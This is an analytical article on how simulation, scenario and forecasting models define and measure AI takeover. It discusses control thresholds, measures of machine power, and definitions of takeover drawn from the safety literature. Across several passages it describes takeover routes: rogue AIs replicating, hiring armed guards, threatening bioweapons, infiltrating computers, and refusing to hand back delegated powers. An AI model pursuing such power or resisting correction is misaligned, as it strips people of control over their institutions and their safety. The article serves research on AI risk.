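# Control thresholds for AI takeover in simulation and scenario models

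## How a model decides that machines have taken over

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain the power to override human decisions. In some accounts this happens quickly, through cyberattack or armed force. In others it takes decades, as firms and governments hand one task after another to machines that do the work more cheaply, until people can no longer reverse the arrangement. Nobody has observed either kind of takeover, so researchers study the possibility with models, working out what follows from assumptions about how machines gain power.

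A model usually produces a trajectory, a record of how some quantity changes over time. The quantity is often the share of some total, such as labour, income, computing power or votes, that belongs to a set of AI systems the modeller has chosen to track (the machine population). To decide whether a trajectory shows a takeover, the modeller needs a rule for when the machines have control, meaning that they can settle outcomes against the opposition of others. The control threshold is the level of share or control that the rule requires. The year or probability a modeller gives for takeover therefore depends on this threshold as well as on the assumptions about machines.

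### Simulations, scenarios and ensembles

In its narrow sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a computer simulation is a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Some simulations apply one set of equations to the whole system at every step. Others, which researchers call agent-based, give each individual its own local rules and have no overall equation. Thomas Schelling's segregation model of 1971 is the classic agent-based case. He placed squares of two colours on a chessboard and gave each a preference about its neighbours, and even mild preferences for similar neighbours produced a fully segregated board after several rounds. (Someone still has to decide how sorted a board must be before it counts as segregated, which is the problem of this subject in miniature.)

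*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, uses equations to track the labour that goes into building new AI systems. It divides the machine labour into two parts: work that supports human oversight, and work that resists oversight and tends to pass that resistance on to later systems. The equations give the rate at which each part grows or shrinks, and the program adds up the changes.

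A much smaller simulation, invented here for illustration, shows the mechanism. Suppose that machines do 5% of the work in some economy, and that each year their share closes one tenth of the gap between its present level and 40%. With *s* for the share and *t* for the year, the model is a single line:

*s*(*t*+1) = *s*(*t*) + 0.1 × [0.40 − *s*(*t*)]

The share is 8.5% after one year, about 28% in year 10 and 36% in year 20, and it then levels off just under 40%. The model's output for this economy consists only of this path, which doesn't establish whether the machines ever took over.

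A scenario model replaces the equations with a story, or with a tree of stories that branch at chosen points. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, is a concrete narrative with two written endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". The group's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes some of the assumptions. The leading AI company, which dominated the American race in the original, now has two rivals only one month behind it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which collects scenarios from the literature, uses the term more broadly. It includes detailed narratives, such as one in which electric utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be optimising for the wrong target, but also a five-premise deductive argument that AI will probably cause human extinction by 2100. A scenario can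 hold detail that no manageable set of equations would capture, but the writer decides what happens at each branch, including whether and when the machines take over.

A single simulation run has a different weakness, because its result applies to only one set of input values and the modeller rarely knows the right ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation that dates milestones such as the full automation of coding. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts 33 parameters in that model and notes that one of them alone could move the coding milestone from 2028 to 2049.

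Modellers deal with this by running a Monte Carlo ensemble. They give each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draw one value for each at random, run the model, and repeat this many times. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for exploring how fast AI capabilities might accelerate, summarises 10,000 such draws. The site's second batch uses a more aggressive guess about the computation needed to automate all productive tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term Monte Carlo more broadly, for any algorithm that uses randomness to calculate the properties of a model, such as one that estimates pi by dropping objects at random onto a square with a circle inside it.

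Ensembles appeal to takeover modellers because they yield a probability. If 300 runs out of 1,000 satisfy the takeover rule, the modeller reports a 30% chance of takeover. That percentage depends on every guess about the inputs and on the rule itself, which determines which runs count as takeovers.

### The four parts of the rule

A complete rule must specify which machines count, what quantity the modeller measures, what level that quantity must reach, and how long it must stay there. The table applies two rules to the imagined economy, and they differ only in the level required.

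| Part of the rule | The 30% rule | The 50% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that count | All AI systems at work in the economy | All AI systems at work in the economy |
| Quantity | Share of labour | Share of labour |
| Level | 30% | 50% |
| Duration | Five years | Five years |
| Verdict | Takeover in year 17 | No takeover, however long the run |

The share first reaches 30% in year 12 (its first crossing time), and the 30% rule is met five years later, in year 17. The 50% rule is never met because the share levels off below 50%. Both columns describe the same run, with the same machines doing the same work in year 17 and in year 50, so a change of label doesn't reflect any change in the economy. Two modellers could agree on every fact about this world and still publish opposite findings because they used different rules.

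The choice of which machines to count can also change whether a model records a takeover. Suppose that half of the machine labour comes from systems that people can correct or switch off at will, and the modeller leaves those out. The remaining share levels off at 20% and never reaches the 30% threshold. Published models differ in what they count. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active AI systems rather than computers or processes, and they treat a controlling program and its internal helpers as one unit when these act as one system. They leave out a copied model that is not yet running, and count it once it can help to add further members to the population. EleutherAI's measure excludes cooperative machine labour, however large its share.

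The choice of quantity matters because machines that do 40% of the work might own no property and cast no votes, so a rule based on votes would register zero. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow erosion of human influence, illustrates one possible future using the fraction of tasks that machines have not yet automated, which falls to zero in a fixed time. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses rank instead of a share. In its economic model, an AI spends resources to increase its power, which lets it seize the holdings of any weaker agent. The catastrophe occurs when the AI becomes the most powerful agent.

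In the imagined economy, the five-year requirement only delays the verdict from year 12 to year 17, but it can change the verdict when the share fluctuates. A run that reaches 31% for one year and then falls back counts as a takeover if the rule requires only a crossing, but not if it requires five years above the line. Some definitions require far longer than five years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to restore it. A simulation that ends after a set number of years cannot show permanence directly, so the modeller has to substitute a condition that the program can check, such as a number of years above the line or a share that has stopped changing.

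### Lines on the output and lines in the equations

The 30% and 50% levels in the table are stipulated thresholds, which a modeller applies to the finished output. They do not affect how the simulated machines and people behave, so a reader can change 30% to 35% and reassess the result without running the program again. EleutherAI's 10% threshold for a "high risk" run is also stipulated, and the group acknowledges choosing it somewhat arbitrarily.

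A dynamic threshold follows from a model's equations and separates trajectories that go different ways. Crawley and Tanaka describe a population of AI systems that can add members to itself and that loses a constant fraction of its members in each period. When the systems collaborate, an attempt to add members becomes more likely to succeed as the population grows. If collaboration is strong enough, there is a critical size below which the population shrinks, because losses outpace additions, and above which it takes off, even though no individual system has become more capable. Ecologists call the same pattern in animals the strong Allee effect. The critical size follows from the rate of loss, the number of members that a success brings in, and the gains from collaboration, so Crawley and Tanaka could move it only by changing one of those quantities, which would also change the trajectories.

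The two differ in whether the level can be deleted without changing the rest of the model. Deleting the 30% line would not change the curve in the imagined economy, but the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model can't be deleted separately because the equations determine it.

A stipulated threshold can also affect the course of a run if the modeller lets actors in the model respond to it. For example, if a simulated government closes data centres as soon as the machines' share reaches 30%, raising that threshold to 35% changes the trajectory. EleutherAI avoids this complication by holding policy fixed throughout a run, so no actor in its model responds to the 10% threshold.

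A dynamic threshold avoids one kind of arbitrariness, because nobody picked it, but it may not be a threshold of control. Crawley and Tanaka's critical size marks the start of self-sustaining growth, and a population that has just passed it might still be small and control very little. In a variant of the imagined economy with a tipping point at 8%, a run starting at 7% sinks to zero, while a run starting at 9% climbs to the 40% plateau. The tipping point is a fact about that economy and a useful place for a warning, but neither run counts as a takeover under the 50% rule. The modeller still has to decide whether passing a tipping point is a takeover or only makes one more likely, and defend that choice.

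### How rarely anyone states a number

Few published models of AI takeover state a numerical threshold, and most describe the condition in words. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how well the American federal government could respond to AI-related threats, describes a hypothetical system that attempts a takeover after acquiring "enough resources and enough influence to confidently overpower humanity". Of the four parts of a rule, this phrase identifies the machine (one system) and names two quantities, but not how to measure them. It gives the level only as "enough" and includes no duration. It also describes when the system attempts a takeover, which may not be when it achieves one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) refers to AI taking over key decision-making processes, but a reader who wanted to simulate this would have to decide which processes are key and how many of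 them AI must take over.

The precise thresholds in forecasting models mostly measure what AI can do or how much work it does, not whether people remain in control. The AI Futures Project's simulation estimates when AI will reach a series of capabilities, from replacing a project's entire coding staff to superintelligence. METR's simpler model, which has 8 parameters, estimates when 99% of AI research and development will be automated. People might still control a research programme that machines carry out almost entirely, or might lose control long before automation reaches 99%, so neither model can date a takeover without a further assumption about control.

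There are good reasons why few models give a numerical threshold for takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap as the capabilities of AI systems minus the human capacity to contain them, but warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure on a single scale. They conclude that the gap provides no universal safety threshold. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, the companion essay to EleutherAI's model, addresses the objection that researchers have no consensus on what "takeover" means. A published threshold like EleutherAI's 10% line is therefore unusual, and even that line only separates high-risk runs from the rest, so a run above it does not necessarily count as a takeover.

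Setting a numerical threshold raises three questions: what to measure and what level of it amounts to control, how much that choice affects the model's dates and probabilities, and whether control requires a majority. In the imagined economy, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% delays the first crossing from year 6 to year 12, and at 50% it is never crossed. A 50% threshold is appealing because a party with more than half of the total holds more than any rival. But the AI in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* wins by being stronger than each other agent individually, which doesn't require it to be stronger than all of them combined.

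## What the machines' share is a share of

A modeller who tracks the machines' share must first choose a total. It could be headcount, compute, effective labour, income, legal ownership, assets under management, military force or decision rights, and the choice can determine whether a scenario counts as a takeover, whatever threshold is then set. Inc. Russia reported that on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers send requests to AI models, software agents handle 7.3 trillion tokens (word fragments that language models read and write) on a seven-day average, against 1.4 trillion for people. Leaving out traffic that OpenRouter classes as mixed, the agents' share is 84%. Agents first overtook people on 6 February 2026, so a 50% rule applied to this total would date a takeover to that day. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens come from models rereading earlier material, and reading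 large amounts of text does not give agents power over people.

### Headcount

A headcount share is the number of AI systems divided by the combined number of AI systems and people, so calculating it requires a definition of one AI system. Crawley and Tanaka define this as an active system that can help add others, and they count a controller and its subagents as one. Each unit has a specified model, set of tools, resource budget and record-keeping method. Recruiting a system that is already running adds a unit. The definition draws on research into botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which distinguishes a machine that an intruder has broken into from one that has joined the network.

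The count depends on that clause about controllers. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem. Those agents would count as 10,000 units if they worked independently, but as one if a single controller directed them all as one system. The definition works well for modelling whether a population grows or dies out, but less well for measuring power. A unit with a small budget counts as much as one with a large budget, and Crawley and Tanaka have to assume that the mix of units stays fixed as the population grows.

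In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument for taking headcount seriously. He wanted to show that AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. He started from the premise that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. He supposed that a system able to do any remote worker's job would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computation used for training could then run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find more efficient ways to run themselves, until they numbered in the billions and had an economy as large as the human one.

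Karnofsky concluded that a population of this size would threaten civilisation as a whole if it set out to disempower people. Inferring control from numbers also assumes that the copies can turn their work into resources of their own and that they act together. Without their own resources, they would be a large workforce running on servers that others own. In 2024, METR applied similar reasoning to rogue agents, AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, and speculated that they might multiply to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people.

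Both arguments predate most of today's hardware. *Counting AGIs*, a comparison of early estimates, reduces them to the available computing power divided by the computing power each system needs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the computation used to train GPT-4 by 115 days of training and got about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 10¹² operations per token, that hardware could produce three million tokens a second. He treated ten tokens a second as one human-equivalent, which gave 300,000 copies of GPT-4. For future systems able to do almost any professional's job, Davidson's figures run from 30 million to 3 trillion, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

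The newest estimate, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is based on chip supply. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027 to work out how many processors manufacturers could build, then multiplies by the number of agents each processor could run. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents the figure of nearly two billion as an upper bound. Hardware due by the end of 2027 could therefore run as many agents as the several hundred million copies that Karnofsky placed around 2036. The comparison overstates what the agents could do, however, because Karnofsky's copies could do anything a remote worker can, and present agents can't.

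Li and Bye count an agent as one continuously running session, so their figure measures capacity. The market-research firm IDC counts only agents that are at work. TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* reports IDC's figures as 28.6 million active agents in 2025, with 79.4 million expected in 2026 and 2.2 billion in 2030. In a world of some 8 billion people, machines would be about 1% of the combined headcount by IDC's figure for 2026 and about 19% by Li and Bye's figure for cheap agents.

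A group of agents also doesn't become more capable in proportion to its size. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with agents working in parallel and finds that adding agents helps a group get through many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam concedes that the data are thin. If he is right, a population of agents could grow a hundredfold and be only slightly better at the difficult planning that a takeover would presumably need.

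### Compute and effective labour

The compute share is the fraction of the world's AI processing power that runs the machine population. Analysts can estimate the total fairly well. The Decoder describes an Epoch AI dataset that covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and relies on financial reports and analyst estimates, because companies often don't disclose exact sales. Sales figures show who bought the chips but not what runs on them. All AI systems together use all of the world's AI compute by definition, so the share is useful to a modeller only when the machine population is a smaller group, such as systems that have escaped their developers. Finding that group's share would require records of workloads inside data centres.

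Compute also translates unevenly into work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In a more extreme case, from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company at the end of 2027 uses 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. A model that tracked headcount would count those copies as a tiny fraction of the world's total, even though their thinking time equals that of 50 million people who never sleep.

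Effective labour is meant to correct for this by expressing machine work as a number of human workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* shows how much the result depends on the conversion. It estimates GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens, so the model's output equals that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the company's computing power by a guess at the human brain's would give about 100,000.

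That interval is so wide that present machines could fall on either side of a takeover threshold set at some share of world labour, depending on how many tokens the modeller equates with one worker. The estimate also covers only tasks that AI can already perform, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Li and Bye count hours instead. Their top-tier agents, running day and night, would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, without adjusting for the speed or quality of the work. EleutherAI's total covers only labour in AI development.

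Even a perfect measure of labour would not show who directs it. In most agrarian societies, peasants did the bulk of the work but had little say in government. Labour gives workers power when they can withhold it and their employers can't replace them, so a model that uses labour to measure control needs an assumption about whether machines could withhold theirs.

### Income, property, force and decisions

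Income is hard to assign to machines because the money an AI system earns, for example by writing software, goes to the company that runs it. Li and Bye calculate that the leading developers' revenues would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold annually. All of that money would belong to companies, so tax records would show no income for machines. A modeller who wants a machine share that can rise above zero has to track either the income that machines generate, which company accounts might reveal, or the income that they manage by deciding how to spend or invest it. The two can differ greatly, since a machine may generate all of a firm's income while the owners decide how to use it.

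Legal ownership is well documented in land registries and shareholder lists, but it is a poor measure of machine power. AI systems generally can't own property under present law, so a scenario model that follows present law will show a machine share of 0% even if machines run everything. Karnofsky imagined AIs persuading, paying or threatening human allies to rent servers and buy land for them. A registry would list the resulting base as human property. AIs could also control cryptocurrency without legally owning it, since whoever holds the key to a wallet can spend what is in it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) notes that recent tests of whether an AI model can replicate itself include setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

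Assets under management are a closer measure of practical power because they include property that a machine manages for somebody else. Fund managers publish their totals, but they don't necessarily report whether an AI system places trades by itself or drafts suggestions that a person usually accepts, and a modeller would need to know which. The owner can also take the money elsewhere, at least while other managers exist and the owner still understands what the machine is doing.

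The obvious way to measure the machines' share of military force is as the fraction of the world's weapons, or of its destructive capacity, that they direct. Governments publish military budgets and some inventories, but outsiders can rarely tell how much of a drone's behaviour its software controls. A fleet of autonomous drones that obeys a general would raise the machines' share but add only to the general's power. Machines might also use force that the measure would miss. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rogue systems could hire people as armed guards for their hardware, ally with states or factions and play them off against one another, or deter attack by threatening to release a bioweapon. Karnofsky added that AIs might infiltrate computers worldwide and disable their opponents' equipment, which would sharply raise their share of working weapons even if they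 acquired none.

Decision rights are the closest of the eight to control. The machines' share here is the fraction of decisions they may make without a person's approval. Company rules, software permissions and approval logs would be evidence of it. The modeller has to weight decisions by importance, or a spam filter would count for more than a central bank because it makes more decisions. If an official approves whatever a system recommends but can still refuse, the machine's share is zero even though its recommendation always prevails. Decision rights can also be revoked, as when a manager changes a setting so that a system can no longer approve loans on its own.

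### Which machines belong to the population

These shares all depend on which AI systems the modeller includes. The total might cover every AI system, only those that act against human wishes, or a single group whose members coordinate with each other.

Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), an outside writer's variation on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, is detailed enough to compare the options. In the scenario, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026, a million by early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year. These figures come from a story with supporting forecasts, not from observation. Of the first 100,000, about 70% exist to earn money, and most of those send it to the people or companies that launched them. Another 20% conduct cyberwarfare and began with state resources. Ånestrand calls all of them rogue because nobody can control them anymore,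 even though many still follow their original instructions. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* uses a narrower definition, in which a rogue AI has escaped human control and also pursues goals of its own. Many of the money-makers might not count as rogue under that definition. Only 3% of the first 100,000, about 3,000 systems, have destructive goals, and they come from separate sources, including curious people, malicious people and systems that accidentally altered themselves.

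A modeller could therefore report 100,000 machines, or 3,000, or the size of the largest cooperating group among them. Counting every AI system in the world would add tens of millions more, going by IDC's forecast for the same year.

A pension fund may belong to its human members while an AI system runs its investments. If the machine population includes all AI systems, the whole fund counts towards its share of managed assets. If it includes only systems that act against human wishes, none of the fund counts as long as the system follows its mandate. The members would have lost control if the system refused the trustees' order to sell, or if the trustees could no longer find anyone able to take over the portfolio. A record of assets under management would not show this, since the fund could stay at the same level for decades in two versions of the model even if the members controlled it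 in only one. In this case I would exclude the fund while the trustees can still move the money, so the model has to represent their ability to do so.

A threshold is also harder to apply when AI systems serve rival owners. Suppose that machines do 60% of the work in an economy and that four competing companies each run a quarter of them. Together, the machines pass a 50% threshold. But each company's systems try to win customers from the other three, so the largest group with a common purpose does only 15% of the work. Adding the four shares makes sense only if the systems would side with one another against their owners. If they did, the relevant share would jump from 15% to 60% without any new chips or additional work. Crawley and Tanaka's rule that recruiting an existing system enlarges the population allows for such jumps.

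Counting every AI system is the easiest option because observers don't need to know what the systems want, but it is also the least informative about control, as the fund and the four companies illustrate. Counting only systems that act against human wishes fits the worry behind most takeover models, but it would miss a system that hides its aims. People's wishes also conflict, so a cyberweapon that obeys one government acts against the wishes of another. Counting a single coordinated group fits the idea of settling outcomes against opposition, since opponents face a group only when its members act together. The study of voting blocs examines in more depth how cohesive a group must be.

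### Averaging several shares

Each measure misses something, so a modeller may want to combine them. The table shows an invented world in which the machine population includes all AI systems.

| Measure | Machines' share | Verdict under a 50% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 90% | Takeover |
| Effective labour | 60% | Takeover |
| Managed income | 20% | No takeover |
| Military force | 5% | No takeover |
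| Legal ownership | 0% | No takeover |

The arithmetic mean of the five shares is (90 + 60 + 20 + 5 + 0) ÷ 5 = 35%, which is not a takeover under a 50% rule. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0% because one share is zero. If a change in the law let machines own 1% of property, the geometric mean would rise to 14%, while the arithmetic mean would rise by 0.2 percentage points.

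Neither average depends on which share belongs to which measure. Swapping two of the entries, so that machines make up 5% of the headcount and direct 90% of military force, leaves both means unchanged, though most people would find that world far more alarming. The arithmetic mean also depends on how many similar measures go into it. If the modeller adds to the original five two measures that closely follow headcount, such as the numbers of messages sent and accounts held, each at 90%, the mean rises to 51% and the verdict changes.

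Political scientists have long faced these difficulties. The Correlates of War project compares the material power of states using the Composite Index of National Capability. A state's score is the unweighted average of its shares of the world total in six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The method is transparent and works for periods with few other statistics, which helps to explain why researchers still use it.

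One objection is that equal weights have no justification beyond simplicity, and another is that steel output was a better guide to power in 1900 than it is now. Total and urban population also overlap, so the index partly counts the same people twice. These problems can produce odd results, such as ranking China above the United States from the mid-1990s, when the United States was much richer and had far more advanced forces. The political scientist Michael Beckley traces such results to the use of gross resources. A large population produces a great deal but consumes most of what it produces, and its government has to feed and police people before it can spend anything on power abroad. He proposes multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per head, so that size counts for less when the population is poor. A machine headcount is open to the same criticism, because every agent uses chips and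 electricity that must be paid for, and two billion cheap agents may leave less to spare than a few million capable ones.

The index also assumes that one government controls a state's steel, soldiers and energy. That is roughly true of most states, but it may not be true of a group of AI systems that belong to competing firms. And the index measures resources, which don't reliably decide conflicts. The United States scored far higher than North Vietnam and still failed to achieve its aims.

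The zero in the geometric mean reflects the reasonable idea that a surplus of one resource may not make up for the complete lack of another. A modeller can express this without averaging by setting a minimum for each resource that seems indispensable, such as half of effective labour and a fifth of military force. The invented world fails that rule because machines hold only 5% of military force. Legal ownership would be a poor choice for a minimum, since machines could run an economy through property that humans still legally own.

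## How much control counts as a takeover

After choosing which machines to count and what to measure, a modeller then decides how much control by those machines counts as a takeover. Published definitions range from requiring AIs to hold all power to requiring only that they make decisions people used to make.

### Definitions from strict to loose

The strictest definition comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates how many people a takeover would kill. He counts a takeover only if misaligned AIs seize "effectively all power", meaning all the power of civilisations that originated on Earth. He defines misaligned AIs as those that egregiously go against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls, so an AI army that conquers the world for a general doesn't qualify. Greenblatt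 excludes power that AIs gain by paying or trading with humans, provided that the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. He also excludes outcomes in which digital post-humans, such as emulations of human minds, hold an appreciable fraction of the power.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a similar condition in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which argued that AIs might seek power on a scale that permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. An earlier step in his argument requires AIs to cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, but he gave no figure for disempowerment. Unlike Greenblatt's condition, which is about what AIs have gained, Carlsmith's is about what humans have lost and requires that loss to be permanent.

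The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage large enough for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that how large it must be depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a dominant power may also have to be safe from present and future attacks. An AI with an engineered virus might be able to kill most people but not protect its data centres from missiles. Bostrom's definition involves an outcome as extreme as Greenblatt's, but requires only that the AI be able to bring it about.

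In an exchange with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, Greenblatt suggested a more practical test: whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. AIs could meet this test without owning most of the world's resources, as long as people couldn't stop them. The test needs to specify how many people, though, since a system that runs a hospital's ventilators could easily kill the patients on them. A modeller would presumably want it to cover nearly everyone.

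*The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a still earlier condition called a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when advanced AI systems have acquired, or could acquire, the means to cause a serious loss of control if triggered, which could happen through misalignment or a malfunction. A society could therefore be vulnerable even while every AI system behaved perfectly and none yet had the means to do harm.

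*The Economics of p(doom)* refers to AI taking over key decision-making processes, which does not require AI to be superior. A central bank that lets an AI system set interest rates has handed over a key decision, even if it can take the decision back the next day. This definition is looser than a state of vulnerability in that it covers societies that delegate a great deal to weak machines, but stricter in that a society at the mercy of strong machines doesn't meet it if it has delegated nothing to them.

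### Capacity, exercise and irreversibility

Much of the disagreement between these definitions comes from mixing three conditions. AIs have the capacity for takeover if an attempt would succeed. They exercise control when outcomes follow their choices despite human opposition. Their control is irreversible if humans could no longer regain it.

A simulation can record the exercise of control directly if it tracks who wins each conflict. Capacity and irreversibility are harder to record because they concern events that may never occur in the run. The program could test for them by copying the state of the world in each simulated year. In one copy, it would make the AIs attempt a takeover. In another, humans would try to switch the AIs off or take back the powers they had delegated. If chance affects the outcome, the program would need many copies, and the modeller would have to decide what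 rate of success is high enough.

Suppose that an attempt by the AIs to take control would succeed from year 12 onwards, that an attempt by humans to reverse the loss of control would fail from year 16 onwards, and that the AIs in the original run take control in year 20. The takeover happens in year 12 under a rule based on capacity and in year 20 under a rule based on exercise. Year 16 is the point of no return, even if nobody has noticed, and daily life might look the same as before until year 20.

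AIs can exercise control without ever passing a point of no return, for example if they seize power in year 12 and people overthrow them in year 14. A modeller who wants to exclude such episodes can require control to be irreversible as well as exercised, but must then run alternative branches of the simulation to test whether people could regain it.

### Three difficult cases

The table applies the definitions to three imagined worlds. In one, AIs could seize power but continue to obey. In another, they hold nearly everything and leave humans a tiny fraction. In the third, people willingly hand their institutions to AIs, then regret it but cannot get them back.

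| Definition | AIs could seize power but obey | AIs hold nearly everything | Regretted handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectively all power (Redwood Research) | No | Yes, if they seized it | Probably not |
| Permanent disempowerment (Carlsmith) | No | Yes, if permanent | Only if the AIs sought the power |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AIs could dominate the world |
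| Could easily kill or torture humans (Greenblatt) | Depends on the meaning of "in control" | Yes | Yes, if humans couldn't stop them |
| State of vulnerability (*The Loss of Control Playbook*) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Delegated decisions (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | Only if they make key decisions | Yes | Yes, from the day of the handover |

It seems better to reserve the word "takeover" for cases where AIs seize control, and to treat the ability to do so as a warning. Many armies could overthrow the civilian governments they serve, but a country whose generals follow orders has not had a coup. The argument for also counting obedient AIs that could seize control is that people keep their freedom only as long as those AIs allow it. A government that waited for AIs to seize control before responding would be too late, so a model built to inform policy might report both when AIs could take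 control and when they do.

The world in which humans keep a tiny fraction of resources follows one of Greenblatt's scenarios. AIs take over violently, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and later give the survivors perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of all resources. Since the total includes resources in space, even that fraction could support an enormous population of digital humans. This still counts as a takeover, however comfortably they live, because the AIs decide how large the fraction is. The word "effectively" in Greenblatt's definition allows for humans keeping a share this small.

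People disagree about how often takeovers would end this way. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that sparing humans would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their eventual resources. A slight preference for human survival could then be enough to stop that expansion from killing everyone, and he gives around a 70% chance that the AIs have such a preference and that it is enough. One reader replied that they couldn't put the chance of AIs caring even a little above 10–15%. The choice between the two rules matters much more if Greenblatt is right, because most takeovers would then leave survivors and a rule based on extinction would not count them. If the reader is right, extinction and loss of control would usually occur together.

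The regretted handover is the hardest of the three to classify. In one version, voters let AI systems run the courts, the police and the national budget because the systems do it better. Twenty years later a majority wants these powers back, but the systems refuse and no one remembers how to run a court. Under a rule based on delegation, the takeover happened at the handover, when everybody was content. Under Greenblatt's strict definition, there may never have been a takeover, because the AIs didn't seize anything and may have acted as their developers intended.

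In his exchange with the Forecasting Research Institute, Greenblatt proposed an extra condition that fits this case better. AIs that people never intended as successors would count. So would intended successors, if the group that appointed them would later think it much better to have aligned them properly or kept control. This condition depends on regret, so the modeller has to choose whose regret counts. It could also miss a takeover if the AIs have persuaded people to be happy with their position. A test of whether people could take back the courts if they tried avoids that problem, because it doesn't depend on whether they want to.

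Greenblatt's two texts also treat peaceful gains differently. In the exchange, he counted it as an existential catastrophe if AIs receive legal rights, compete peacefully and end up with most resources through their own labour. His notes for Redwood Research exclude power gained through honoured trade. The positions are compatible because the exchange was about humanity's long-run potential and the notes are about deaths. The AIs in the peaceful scenario also ignore some claims, such as humanity's claim to space. But a modeller who adopts "Greenblatt's definition" still has to specify which one.

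### Asking forecasters

Researchers who ask people for the probability of an AI catastrophe must also define it, and the forecasts can then show how people respond to that definition. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the most detailed attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

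The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were "skeptics" who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) and two were experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected each to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls. They also looked for questions, most of them answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the results do not represent the views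 of forecasters or AI researchers in general.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse requires annual world GDP below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or a human population below one million, continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a chosen panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. If all humans choose to become digital entities, that does not count.

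The definition of catastrophe does not consider who holds power. It would include terrorists using AI to design a virus that killed everyone, even if no AI had taken control, but exclude AIs ruling the Earth while keeping two million people alive in a prosperous economy. It is also unclear whose output counts toward GDP. The researchers excluded production by AIs outside human control from a separate question on economic growth, but did not do so in their definition of catastrophe. A world with highly productive AIs and destitute people might therefore pass or fail the GDP test, depending on how the judges interpreted it.

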